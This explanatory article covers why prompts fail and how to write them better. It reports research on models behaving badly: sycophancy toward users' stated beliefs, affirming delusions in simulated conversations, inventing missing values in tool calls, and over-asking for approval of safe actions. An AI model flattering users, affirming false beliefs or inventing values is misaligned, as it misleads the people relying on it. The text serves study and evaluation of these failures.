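Selecting which requirements to state worked somewhat better. Yang and colleagues built an optimizer that tried different subsets of the requirements and scored the outputs against all 20. It raised Llama's average by 3.8 points over the prompts with 19 requirements and made the prompts 41–45% shorter. Another optimizer, which rewrote the prompt using feedback on each requirement, gained 5.8 points. Neither improved travel advice by as much as one point. Both also need a reliable check for every requirement, so someone must first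 identify each one, including details such as the visa reminder.

More capable models may guess better, but they can't infer a private convention that is missing from their input. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the engineer Thariq Shihipar, has a category for things so obvious to someone that they would never write them down but would recognise them on sight. Larkfield's habit of counting from delivery is an example. According to the guide, Claude often fills gaps in a vague request with industry best practice, which may not fit the task. Shihipar finds that the quality of Fable's work now depends mainly on how well the person clarifies such unknowns. He bases this on his own experience with coding and gives no measurements.

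### Requests with several readings

An ambiguous instruction addresses the subject, but its wording allows more than one reading. OpenAI's guide to adapting prompts for GPT-4.1 gives the example "Do not include irrelevant information." GPT-4.1 follows instructions closely, so if the prompt doesn't define "irrelevant", the model may apply the instruction literally and leave out essential details or include too many.

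Suppose Larkfield adds that line to its system prompt, and a customer asks whether she can get her money back for a rug she bought in the sale. The assistant has to decide what counts as relevant. If it includes only what directly answers her question, it replies, "No, we don't refund sale goods." That is true, but it doesn't tell her that the same policy would have let her exchange the rug. OpenAI's improved wording names the main topic and lists what to exclude, such as personal anecdotes and unrelated history. The guide offers this as an illustration and reports no failure rates.

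The guide also has GPT-4.1 look for ambiguities in a prompt and repair them. Its test case is a prompt for an LLM judge that compares two answers. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail without ranking them, and permits a tie without defining one. GPT-4.1 flagged both problems. Its revision tells the judge to weigh all the criteria equally unless the user's instructions indicate otherwise, and to declare a tie only if the answers are equally strong on every criterion. The new prompt is clearer, but no person decided that creativity should count as much as accuracy, or that two answers with different strengths can't tie. These rules are still guesses, but they are made once and written into the prompt, where the developer can read and correct them.

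Ambiguity does more damage when the output is an action. A Larkfield customer who ordered two lamps, one for $60 and one for $90, might write, "One of my lamps arrived broken. Please refund it." The refund tool requires an amount, so once the model starts writing the tool call, it has to include a number for the call to be valid. Both prices are in the order record, and the model may refund $60 when the $90 lamp was the broken one.

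*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, measured a closely related failure. It changed requests for tool use in several ways, such as adding superfluous details, asking for values in other units or leaving out a required value. Leaving out a required value reduced accuracy the most, because models tended to invent the value when they should have held back the call. In an example from *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), a tool needs a first name, surname and age, but the user supplies only the names. The test checks whether the model asks for the age or makes one up.

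*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports little progress on tool use across model generations, except in Google's Gemini models, which had started with low scores. Reasoning before answering helped little.

### Questions that take something false for granted

Phare also contains questions based on satirical news. In one, the user asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. No such plan exists. In the sample answer, a model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement, code-named "Colère" (rage), between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni.

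The question's form helps to explain the answer. "Which country" calls for the name of a country, and once the model has written "Italy", the most natural continuation is an explanation of Italy's role. To correct the premise, the model would have to start with something other than a country's name. Similarly, a Larkfield customer might write, "Since lamps have a 60-day return period, where do I find the return label?" An assistant that only explains where to find the label leaves the customer's mistake uncorrected, even though the policy in its prompt gives 30 days. The customer then posts the lamp on day 45 and gets no refund.

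A false claim is easier to spot when the question asks directly whether it is true. Berenstein found that reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were better than other models at rejecting false claims presented explicitly, but had no statistically significant advantage with leading questions or subtle false premises. Perhaps reasoning models use the extra reasoning to answer the question without checking its premise. The two groups also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. All these models now have successors.

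### Stated beliefs and confident tone

Users who want a particular answer often reveal it in the prompt. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as agreeing with and flattering users, even when this makes the answer less correct. It adds a broader form, social sycophancy, in which a model is too protective of the user's desired self-image. Social sycophancy can occur where there is no correct answer to compare with, for example when someone asks for advice about a quarrel.

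In 2023, Sharma and colleagues published tests that change only the user's hint. In the first, a model answers a question without a hint, then answers it again with the user's opinion attached. The user may favour the correct answer, doubt it or favour a particular wrong one, and the test measures how accuracy changes. In the second, the user asks for feedback on a piece of work and claims to like it, dislike it, have written it or not have written it. The work stays the same, so warmer feedback for its supposed author is a prompt-induced change.

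Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a rerun of these tests. Claude Opus 4 behaved much like earlier Claude models, with a slight but detectable tendency to reject correct answers the user doubted, and it gave warmer feedback on work the user claimed to have written or to like very much. Anthropic's other checks found less of this behavior. In one, an automated auditor presented a controversial view, then rewound the conversation and presented the opposite view, and the models' own positions stayed very consistent. In another, simulated users claimed supernatural powers or promoted conspiracy theories, and Claude pushed back in the vast majority of conversations but sometimes gave in when the user insisted. These results are compatible, because a tendency too small to stand out in single conversations can still show up in a comparison of averages.

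Le Jeune and colleagues tested the effect of tone on 17 models, none of which reasoned before answering. They used three levels of confidence to present false or controversial claims about subjects such as alternative medicine, urban legends and UFO sightings. An unsure user asked "Could it be true that...", a confident one wrote "Many people seem to agree that..." and a very confident one wrote "I firmly believe that...". More confident wording significantly reduced debunking, by up to 15%, in 10 of the models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. The three Claude models and the three Llama models showed no significant effect.

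The test could easily have missed a small effect in the other seven models. Each model gave about 227 answers to unsure users and 353 to the rest. If a model debunks about 80% of claims, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so a real drop of five points would usually not be statistically significant. The templates also differ in more than tone. "Many people seem to agree" appeals to popularity, and the "I firmly believe" template contains no question, so a model may treat it as an opinion to discuss and not as a claim to check.

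Some deference to the user is reasonable, since people's statements are evidence. By Bayes' rule, an assertion changes the odds that a claim is true as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{asserted})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{asserted})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{asserted} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{asserted} \mid \text{false})}$$

If a claim has a 5% chance of being true, and people are twice as likely to assert it when it is true as when it is false, then hearing someone assert it raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:19, which is still below a 10% chance. For well-documented falsehoods like many of those in Phare, a user's firm tone should hardly matter. But when a customer reports that her lamp arrived broken, she has seen the lamp and the assistant hasn't, so believing her isn't sycophancy.

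A user's wording may lead to a sycophantic answer by shaping what the model assumes about the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state such assumptions, for example that the user seeks validation, is right or knows more than the model. The researchers expected these assumptions to increase sycophancy and the assumption that a user seeks objectivity to reduce it, but the objectivity assumption increased it. Asking for an objective view may therefore not produce a more critical answer.

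Agreeing with a user is especially dangerous when the user's belief is a delusion. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models in 16 simulated conversations each, and the models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tried to correct this with small additions to the conversation, such as telling the model to be honest. The model challenged the delusion, then returned to affirming it within a few turns. It had the knowledge to recognise the problem, because it criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them in isolation. Most of Luthra's trials used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the samples were small.

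The wording of an instruction against sycophancy also matters. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested two such instructions. One begins "Be skeptical of information that comes directly from the user", and the other "Do not agree with statements solely because they are presented by the user". The first would be a poor choice for Larkfield, because the customer is often the only source for what was in the parcel. The second still lets the assistant believe the customer when it has a reason to.

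### When to ask, assume or correct

Earlier research reviewed in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that conversational models respond to underspecified requests by hedging, refusing, clarifying or interrogating the user. Often they do none of these, because they don't notice the problem. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models struggled to detect ambiguity.

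When a model does notice, a simple comparison of costs helps. Let $p$ be the chance that its best guess is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, $q$ the chance that a question would settle the matter, and $c$ the cost of asking. A question is worthwhile if

$$q \, p \, L > c$$

With the two lamps, a guess is wrong half the time, and each error costs $30. If the customer's reply would settle the matter 95% of the time, the question is worth about $14, far more than a few seconds of her time. For the return policy, $q$ is close to zero, because the customer can say when her lamp arrived but doesn't know which date the shop counts from. Only the shop's staff can answer that, and one answer from them would settle all later cases.

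This is a reason to ask questions while the developer is writing the prompt. Anthropic's guide suggests having Claude interview the developer, one question at a time, starting with those whose answers would change the design. The developer's answers may spare thousands of customers from being asked the same questions later.

Judging each question on its own can hide the harm of asking too often. If each question leads 5% of the remaining customers to give up, four questions lose almost 19% of them. Frequent questions also teach people to click through without reading, so $q$ falls.

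An assumption is better when a mistake would do little harm or be easy to reverse, especially if the model states the assumption. A reply such as "I've counted from the day your lamp arrived" lets the customer or staff object. For longer coding tasks, Anthropic's guide suggests telling Claude to choose the conservative option when it has to depart from the plan, log the decision and keep going. It isn't always obvious which option is conservative, though. Refusing the refund, for example, protects the shop's money but wrongs the customer.

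Correcting users can also introduce errors. If 20 of 1,000 customer messages contain a false premise, an assistant that catches 90% of those but also disputes true premises in 5% of the other 980 makes 18 justified corrections and 49 unjustified ones. Users may not welcome even the justified ones. Berenstein found almost no link between a model's rating in head-to-head user votes and its resistance to misinformation, and suspects that voters prefer models that don't contradict them.

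An assistant makes fewer unjustified corrections if it disputes only what it can check. If a customer mentions a 60-day return period, the assistant can compare that with the policy in its prompt and politely give the right figure. But it has no record of a lamp's condition on arrival, so it would do better to accept the customer's word about that or ask for a photograph.

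## Too many, too strict or conflicting instructions

Writing down every missing requirement makes a prompt long, and Yang and colleagues found that models met each requirement less often as the list grew. Even a short addition can do harm, as in April 2026, when two sentences about length added to its prompt made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse at programming.

### The Claude Code incident

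Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this made it smarter on hard problems but used more output tokens. To shorten its output, the company added two limits to Claude Code's system prompt. One told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words", and the other capped final responses at 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal tests and released the prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

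While investigating users' complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic's engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt and measuring what changed. They used a broader set of evaluations than before, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April, four days after releasing them.

The drop is less likely to be due to chance because two models showed it. Still, a team that runs many evaluations may well see a small drop in one of them by chance, and Anthropic did not publish this evaluation's name or margin of error. The company also blames the limits "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same two sentences might do no harm in a different prompt.

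Anthropic didn't explain how the limits hurt coding. One plausible explanation is that a model limited to 25 words between tool calls may leave out a finding or a reason that it needs later, since that text becomes part of the prompt for its next step. The exception for tasks that require more detail covered only the final response.

The length limits were the last of three changes behind the complaints:

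| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Only the length limits changed the wording of an instruction, and they can't have caused any complaint made before 16 April. The overlapping dates and models made the decline look broad and inconsistent, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

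### How compliance falls as instructions accumulate

Suppose that a prompt contains $n$ instructions and that a model follows each with probability $p$, regardless of whether it follows the others. The chance that it follows all of them is

$$P(\text{all}) = p^n$$

If a model follows each of 50 instructions 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all 50 in about 61% of its answers. To follow all 50 in 90% of its answers, it would have to follow each one 99.8% of the time. At 99%, the model breaks an average of only 0.5 instructions per answer, so the damage depends on which one it breaks. If Larkfield Home's refund assistant had 50 rules, forgetting a greeting would hardly matter, but issuing a $450 refund without approval would be far more serious.

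The formula gives every instruction the same $p$, although some are much harder to follow than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one instruction at a time. The model avoided commas every time and included required keywords 98% of the time, but met sentence-count requirements only 73% of the time. A model can't follow a whole list more often than it follows the hardest item, so a single sentence-count requirement could keep GPT-4o from following the whole list more than 73% of the time, however easy the other instructions were.

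The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same as the list grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked every rule. Five rules appeared in every prompt, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in the longer lists as it did with 10 rules, its results would have fallen much more slowly than they did:

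| Number of rules | Essays that obeyed every rule | Prediction from the 10-rule result | Rate per rule that would give the measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | – | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 59.9% | – |

The gap is more striking because the added rules were the easier kind. One likely reason is that all the rules apply to the same short essay. Required words use up part of a fixed word count, and banned words leave fewer ways to fit them in. Rewriting the rules as bullet points, plain lines, prose or a table didn't prevent the collapse. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two of the models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

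*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) presents IFScale, the best-known test of long lists of instructions. A model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given keywords. Of the 20 models tested, the best included 68% of the keywords when there were 500. The strongest reasoning models stayed nearly perfect up to about 150 keywords and then declined, others lost accuracy steadily, and the weakest dropped early and levelled off at 7–15%.

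When models in IFScale missed a keyword, they usually left it out rather than using a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability". With around 150–200 keywords, they were most likely to miss those later in the list. Above 300, position mattered less because they missed keywords throughout the list. Putting the most important instructions first may therefore help with a moderately overloaded prompt, but much less with an extremely overloaded one.

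These results are out of date for keywords. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reran the test in May 2026 and enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words, because new models scored 100% with 500 keywords. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the keywords in lists of up to 5,000, with one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss keywords at about 750. Some failures were also new. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical.

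Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, concludes that developers can now write very long and detailed prompts, though it accepts that keywords are only a proxy for other instructions. Keyword instructions seem to be unusually easy to follow. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs or keeping every word within a range of lengths. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but when given seven constraints, it satisfied them all less than half the time. For 12 of the 15 models, the success rate fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

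In Vasileva's test, the requirement to include a particular word was among the constraints least affected by adding others. The model meets it as soon as the word appears, whereas it can break an exact word count with any later sentence. Constraints on structure, such as the number of sentences or paragraphs, lost about twice as much of their original success rate with each added constraint as constraints on vocabulary. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on the kind of instruction. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) found a similar dependence on the task when GPT-4o mini was given rules for replacing words in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, but reached that accuracy with only 18 or 19 when replacements were as dense as possible.

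Vasileva also tested whether instructions fail independently, as the formula assumes. Within a model, the failure of one constraint was only weakly linked to the failure of another, with an average correlation of 0.07. The main exceptions shared a feature of the output. A wrong number of sentences, for example, breaks every constraint that depends on the sentence count. What the simple formula gets wrong is mainly the fixed $p$. Averaged over all models, the success rate per constraint with $k$ constraints was close to

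$$p(k) = 0.72 \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

At eight constraints this gives 41%, and 41% to the power of eight is 0.08%, yet 5.7% of the answers satisfied all eight. Averaging over very different models can produce such a gap. If one model follows each instruction 80% of the time and another 2%, their average is 41%. The better model follows all eight in 17% of its answers and the other in almost none, so the average rate of following all eight is about 8%. A developer who wants to use the formula therefore needs the rates for their own model and instructions rather than a benchmark average.

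Asking the models to plan before writing didn't raise the number of constraints they could handle. Having a model check and revise its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by one or two at most. Taking the best of five requires a program that can recognise a successful answer, which is easy to write for a word count but hard to write for a friendly tone.

### Instructions that contradict each other

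Some lists of instructions are impossible to follow in full because the instructions conflict. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to 20 instructions chosen at random from a set of 22. With one instruction, the three models followed it about 96% of the time. With 20, the rate fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. The instruction to output valid JSON, a data format that programs can read, caused the most trouble because it is incompatible with nine of the others. In one answer, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which left no place for the "Assumptions" heading or the closing summary line that the prompt also required.

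A random list of 20 out of the 22 instructions includes the JSON instruction 91% of the time. A model that obeys it can follow at most about 12 of the 20, so part of the decline comes from the prompts and would occur with any model. Models also failed at possible combinations. After setting aside 15 impossible pairs, Anand and Chattaraj found that in about 12% of the other 216 pairs, the two instructions failed together more often than their separate failure rates predicted. Sonnet, for example, never wrote exactly five bullet points and included an "Assumptions" section in the same answer. The 12% figure depends on the statistical rule used to identify a conflict.

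They also had a model rewrite each list by grouping related instructions, merging duplicates and stating which instruction takes priority in a conflict. This raised the rate by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3 for Gemini but made no reliable difference for Sonnet. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) likewise identifies conflict as an important reason performance falls as instructions accumulate. Its method works on the answer after the model has written it, and improved compliance by up to 4 points with ten instructions.

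OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 shows how contradictions can hide in a prompt that reads well. Its example is CareFlow, an assistant that books medical appointments. Two pairs of instructions conflict:

| One instruction | Another instruction | OpenAI's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the patient's profile before doing anything else | In an emergency, direct the patient to call 911 immediately | Skip the lookup in an emergency |
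| Never schedule an appointment without explicit consent in the patient's chart | In urgent cases, assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient | Assign the slot after informing the patient |

A model told to always look up a patient's profile first must either break that rule or delay telling a patient with severe chest pain to call 911. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile such conflicting instructions, when another model might simply pick one. Contradictions can therefore hurt performance more in a model that follows instructions carefully.

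The new emergency rule settles the first conflict. The consent rule still has a gap, because a patient can be informed of a booking without consenting to it. Another line in the prompt lets the model hold a slot tentatively and request confirmation when the patient's consent status is unknown. Applying that procedure to every urgent case without recorded consent would remove the contradiction. OpenAI reports that resolving the conflicts made GPT-5's reasoning much more efficient, but gives no failure rates for either version of the prompt.

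Larkfield's prompt contains a milder case. The system prompt tells the assistant to issue a refund whenever the customer is entitled to one, but the policy requires staff approval above $200. A customer who returns an unused $450 armchair on time is entitled to a refund, so a literal reading of the system prompt favors issuing it immediately. The developer could remove the conflict by adding "after staff approval if it is above $200".

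Contradictions are harder to spot when the instructions come from different sources. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes single requests in which Claude Code received both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The text of these requests came from the system prompt, the user and the agent's skills (files of instructions for particular kinds of work). Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it needed more reasoning to do so.

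The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but also more sensitive to the contents of its context. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file can make it pause and stop work early. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files and stating in the prompt that the user's instructions take priority over a skill's. It also suggests asking the model which file and instruction made it stop, with the instruction quoted. The model may misidentify the cause, so rerunning the task without the quoted line is a useful check.

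### Limits on length and format

A length limit can make an answer worse even when it is easy to follow. Phare, the benchmark that tested leading questions, also found that instructions to answer concisely made most of the models evaluated less factually reliable and reduced resistance to hallucination by up to 20%. A likely reason is that a model can accept a false premise in a word but needs at least a sentence to correct it.

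Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had already solved and derived five constraints from each correct answer, covering length, keywords, structure, style and method. They then gave the model the same problems with these constraints added, which should have made no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 96.7% of the mathematics problems and 92.6% of the coding tasks, but only 85.0% of the questions that required it to combine several facts. GPT-4.1-mini solved only 50.8% of the coding tasks it had solved before.

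Some of these failures would have happened without the constraints. Problems that a model solved once include some lucky successes, and the model will fail a few of those on a second attempt. As a control, Qi and colleagues paraphrased the mathematics problems to the same length as the constrained versions, without adding any constraint. Six models solved an average of 94.6% of the paraphrased problems, compared with 89.4% of the constrained ones. The constraints therefore explain about half of the 10.6-point loss from 100%, and the rest probably comes from rewording the problems and running them again.

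In the failed answers, the constraints had either misdirected the model's reasoning or led it to leave out part of a correct solution. The models also gave the constraints more weight when writing failed answers than successful ones. The constraints may have distracted the models, but a model might also return to the constraints more often when it is already having trouble with the task.

Researchers disagree about whether strict output formats harm reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that requiring formats such as JSON lowered scores on reasoning tasks, and that stricter requirements generally lowered them more. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it gave its answer before writing any reasoning.

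The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, replied that the comparison had used different prompts for the structured and free-form answers. When it matched the prompts and reran three reasoning tasks with a small Llama model, structured output did at least as well as free-form output. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its objection is sound, because a test of format has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

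The two findings are compatible if much of the harm comes from how a developer designs the format. A schema that puts the reasoning first lets the model work through the problem before it fills in the answer. Models that reason before they start the visible output should depend less on the order of the fields. Still, Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal in which a requirement on the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

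A short answer is safer if the prompt specifies what must stay in it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* suggests telling the model to keep all required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps, and to cut introductions, repetition and generic reassurance first. At Larkfield, "be brief" could lead the assistant to omit the deadline for returning a lamp. "State the decision, the reason and the deadline, and leave out everything else" also asks for a short answer, but it specifies the information the customer needs.

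### Prompts written for older models

A rule that improved one model can make its successor worse. Suppose following a rule leads to the right action in 90% of cases. A model that would otherwise choose correctly 70% of the time gains 20 percentage points by following it, but a successor that would otherwise choose correctly 97% of the time loses 7. The loss is larger when the successor follows instructions more reliably, because a model that sometimes ignored the rule would avoid some of the errors.

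When the code editor Cursor adopted GPT-5, its prompt told the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and to make sure it had the full picture before replying. According to OpenAI's guide, this had worked well with older models that needed encouragement. But GPT-5 was already thorough, and on small tasks it searched repeatedly when it could have answered from memory. When Cursor softened the wording, the model made better decisions about when to search.

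In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had cut Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its more advanced models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic had accepted that this rule was sometimes wrong, because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells Claude to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic moved detailed guidance on code review and verification into skills, which Claude loads only when it needs them.

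In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed two members of the team about the cut. Cat Wu described finding rules that were true 90% of the time. One was to always verify changes to a user interface, which is excessive when the user only wants to reword a label. The team also removed many prohibitions because they could confuse Claude when they conflicted with a user's request. Older models still get the full prompt, so the cut is not evidence that short prompts suit every model.

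Some of the deleted text consisted of examples. Anthropic used to recommend examples for teaching Claude to use tools, but found that they confine the newest models to a narrow range of solutions. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot examples consistently lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1, and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format.

Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding one solved example made models much less sensitive to changes in the prompt. An example can help a model that would otherwise have to infer what kind of answer the user wants, but a model that already understands the task may copy the example's incidental details. If every example in Larkfield's prompt ended in a refund, the assistant might grant refunds too readily. OpenAI advises keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured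 weakness.

OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, while cutting total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. It calls these ranges "directional" and tells developers to check them on their own tasks. It doesn't describe the tasks, the number of runs or the length of the original prompts. A repetitive prompt leaves more room for improvement than a carefully edited one. The ranges also don't show how much of the gain came from removing repeated instructions and how much from removing examples or simplifying tool descriptions.

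Anthropic's claim of "no measurable loss" has a similar weakness. In April, weeks of tests had found no problem with the length limits, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed the drop. Average coding scores are also a poor guide to rare accidents. Anthropic wrote some of its old guidance to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. If removing a warning raised the rate of such accidents from 1 in 100,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000, an evaluation with 1,000 tasks would probably show no accidents either way.

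OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that must always hold, including safety rules and required output fields. For matters of judgment, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends describing how to decide. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guide also warns that repeating instructions to ask before acting can make the model request approval for safe actions that the user already expects.

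Length instructions need checking with each new model because the default response length keeps changing. Anthropic added its length limits when Opus 4.7 proved more verbose than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise than earlier models and advises developers to revisit instructions such as "be concise". Keeping an old request for brevity can make already short answers too short.

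OpenAI recommends trimming an existing prompt by starting from a version that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and repeating the same tests after each removal. At Larkfield, "be friendly" might be unnecessary with a new model. The rule that the 30 days run from delivery has to stay, since no model would have that information unless the prompt included it.

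## Long contexts and long conversations

Larkfield's rule that the 30 days run from delivery can be in the prompt and still have no effect on the answer. The prompt grows with every message, order record and reply. Suppose a customer has exchanged forty messages with the assistant about three orders, and it now refuses to refund the lamp that arrived 24 days ago. She would probably conclude that it forgot the rule, but four different failures could produce that refusal:

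| Failure | What the prompt contains | Change that should fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The rule is missing because software cut the text to fit a limit | Put the missing text back |
| Position effect | The rule is there, but in a place where the model makes little use of it | Move the rule and change nothing else |
| Distraction | The rule is there, along with irrelevant or similar text, such as last year's policy | Replace that text with neutral text of the same length |
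| Carry-over | The rule is there, along with an earlier wrong answer from the assistant | Replace the assistant's earlier replies and keep the customer's messages |

When testing whether a passage in a long prompt harms the output, the replacement text should be as long as the original. Deleting the passage also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it, so an improvement could come from the missing content, the shorter prompt, or the new position of the later text.

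### Text cut off at the limit

The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Instructions, tool descriptions, documents and the conversation all have to fit, usually with room left for the answer. Even an unchanged prompt can stop fitting if the developer switches to a model whose tokenizer produces more tokens. If a request is too long, the provider may reject it with an error, which a developer will notice. To avoid the error, a harness may drop the oldest messages or the end of a long document. This silent truncation is harder to notice because the model still answers fluently from what remains. In the forty-message chat, the first message dropped might be the one in which the customer said she had never used the lamp.

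Some harnesses shorten the conversation history well before the context window is full. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's coding agent Codex by default replaces its history with a summary before it reaches 272,000 tokens. Cost may be one reason. Epoch AI calculates that a request to Claude Opus 5 with 900,000 tokens of stored context costs $0.45 for that context alone, nine times as much as one with 100,000. Harness faults can also remove text. In spring 2026, one caused Claude Code to keep deleting the model's earlier reasoning.

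The saved text of the request shows whether truncation happened. Asking the model is less reliable, because it cannot detect that a rule it never received is missing.

### Where the relevant text stands

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported the best-known position effect. It tested models on a question and a set of documents, varying the position of the document that contained the answer. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when that document was near the beginning or end and much lower in between, with severe losses for GPT-3.5 and the Claude model of the time. The 2026 paper derives this curve from the architecture of transformers, the type of network these models use.

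Later tests found other patterns. *HELMET* (2024) placed a fact at six evenly spaced depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 11 positions on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found no notable difference between positions. It tested position on only one simple search task, so position may still matter in other tasks.

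*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews research in which the effect of position varied with the model, the input length and the task. The effect was marginal in practical retrieval systems, which search a collection and put the best matches in the prompt. Passages in a position that the model underuses have less influence on the output, whether they are relevant or distracting, so the harm and the benefit partly cancel out. Moving a crucial instruction to the beginning or end of a prompt is easy to try, but the 2023 curve is no longer a good guide to whether it will help.

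### Length and distracting text

In Chroma's test, accuracy fell as the text grew, but the position of the relevant fact made no notable difference. Chroma planted a fact in essays or scientific papers and asked about it, varying only the amount of surrounding text across eight lengths. Accuracy fell faster when the question and the fact were less similar in meaning, as when a customer asks about "getting my money back" and the policy refers to "returns". The models could answer such questions in short texts, so the questions themselves were not too hard.

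Accuracy also fell when the text contained distractors, passages that resembled the answer but did not answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. A distractor gave the best advice from a college professor, which was to write every day. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it more, especially in long texts. The Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences in the surrounding text, for reasons that remain unclear.

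Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has an interest in showing that long prompts work badly. However, it published its code, and the finding fits earlier work. Kostić and colleagues review research in which unrelated text lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems and irrelevant details about patients misled some models on medical questions.

Part of the explanation may lie in attention, the operation by which a model draws on other tokens in the prompt. It computes a score for each token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Take a simplified case with one relevant token of score $s$, $k$ distracting tokens of score $d$ and $n$ irrelevant tokens of score 0. The weight on the relevant token is

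$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + k e^d + n}$$

With $s = 8$ and no distractors, the weight is 75% among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but only 3% among 100,000. Adding four distractors with $d = 7$ to the shorter text reduces the weight from 75% to 36%. Real models combine many such steps and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, so the formula can't predict a model's accuracy. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* adds another likely cause: long sequences are rarer than short ones in training data.

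Newer models with the same advertised window still differ widely. MRCR is a test built from a long conversation with several similar requests, in which the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. The blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives these scores for the version with eight such requests:

| Model | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
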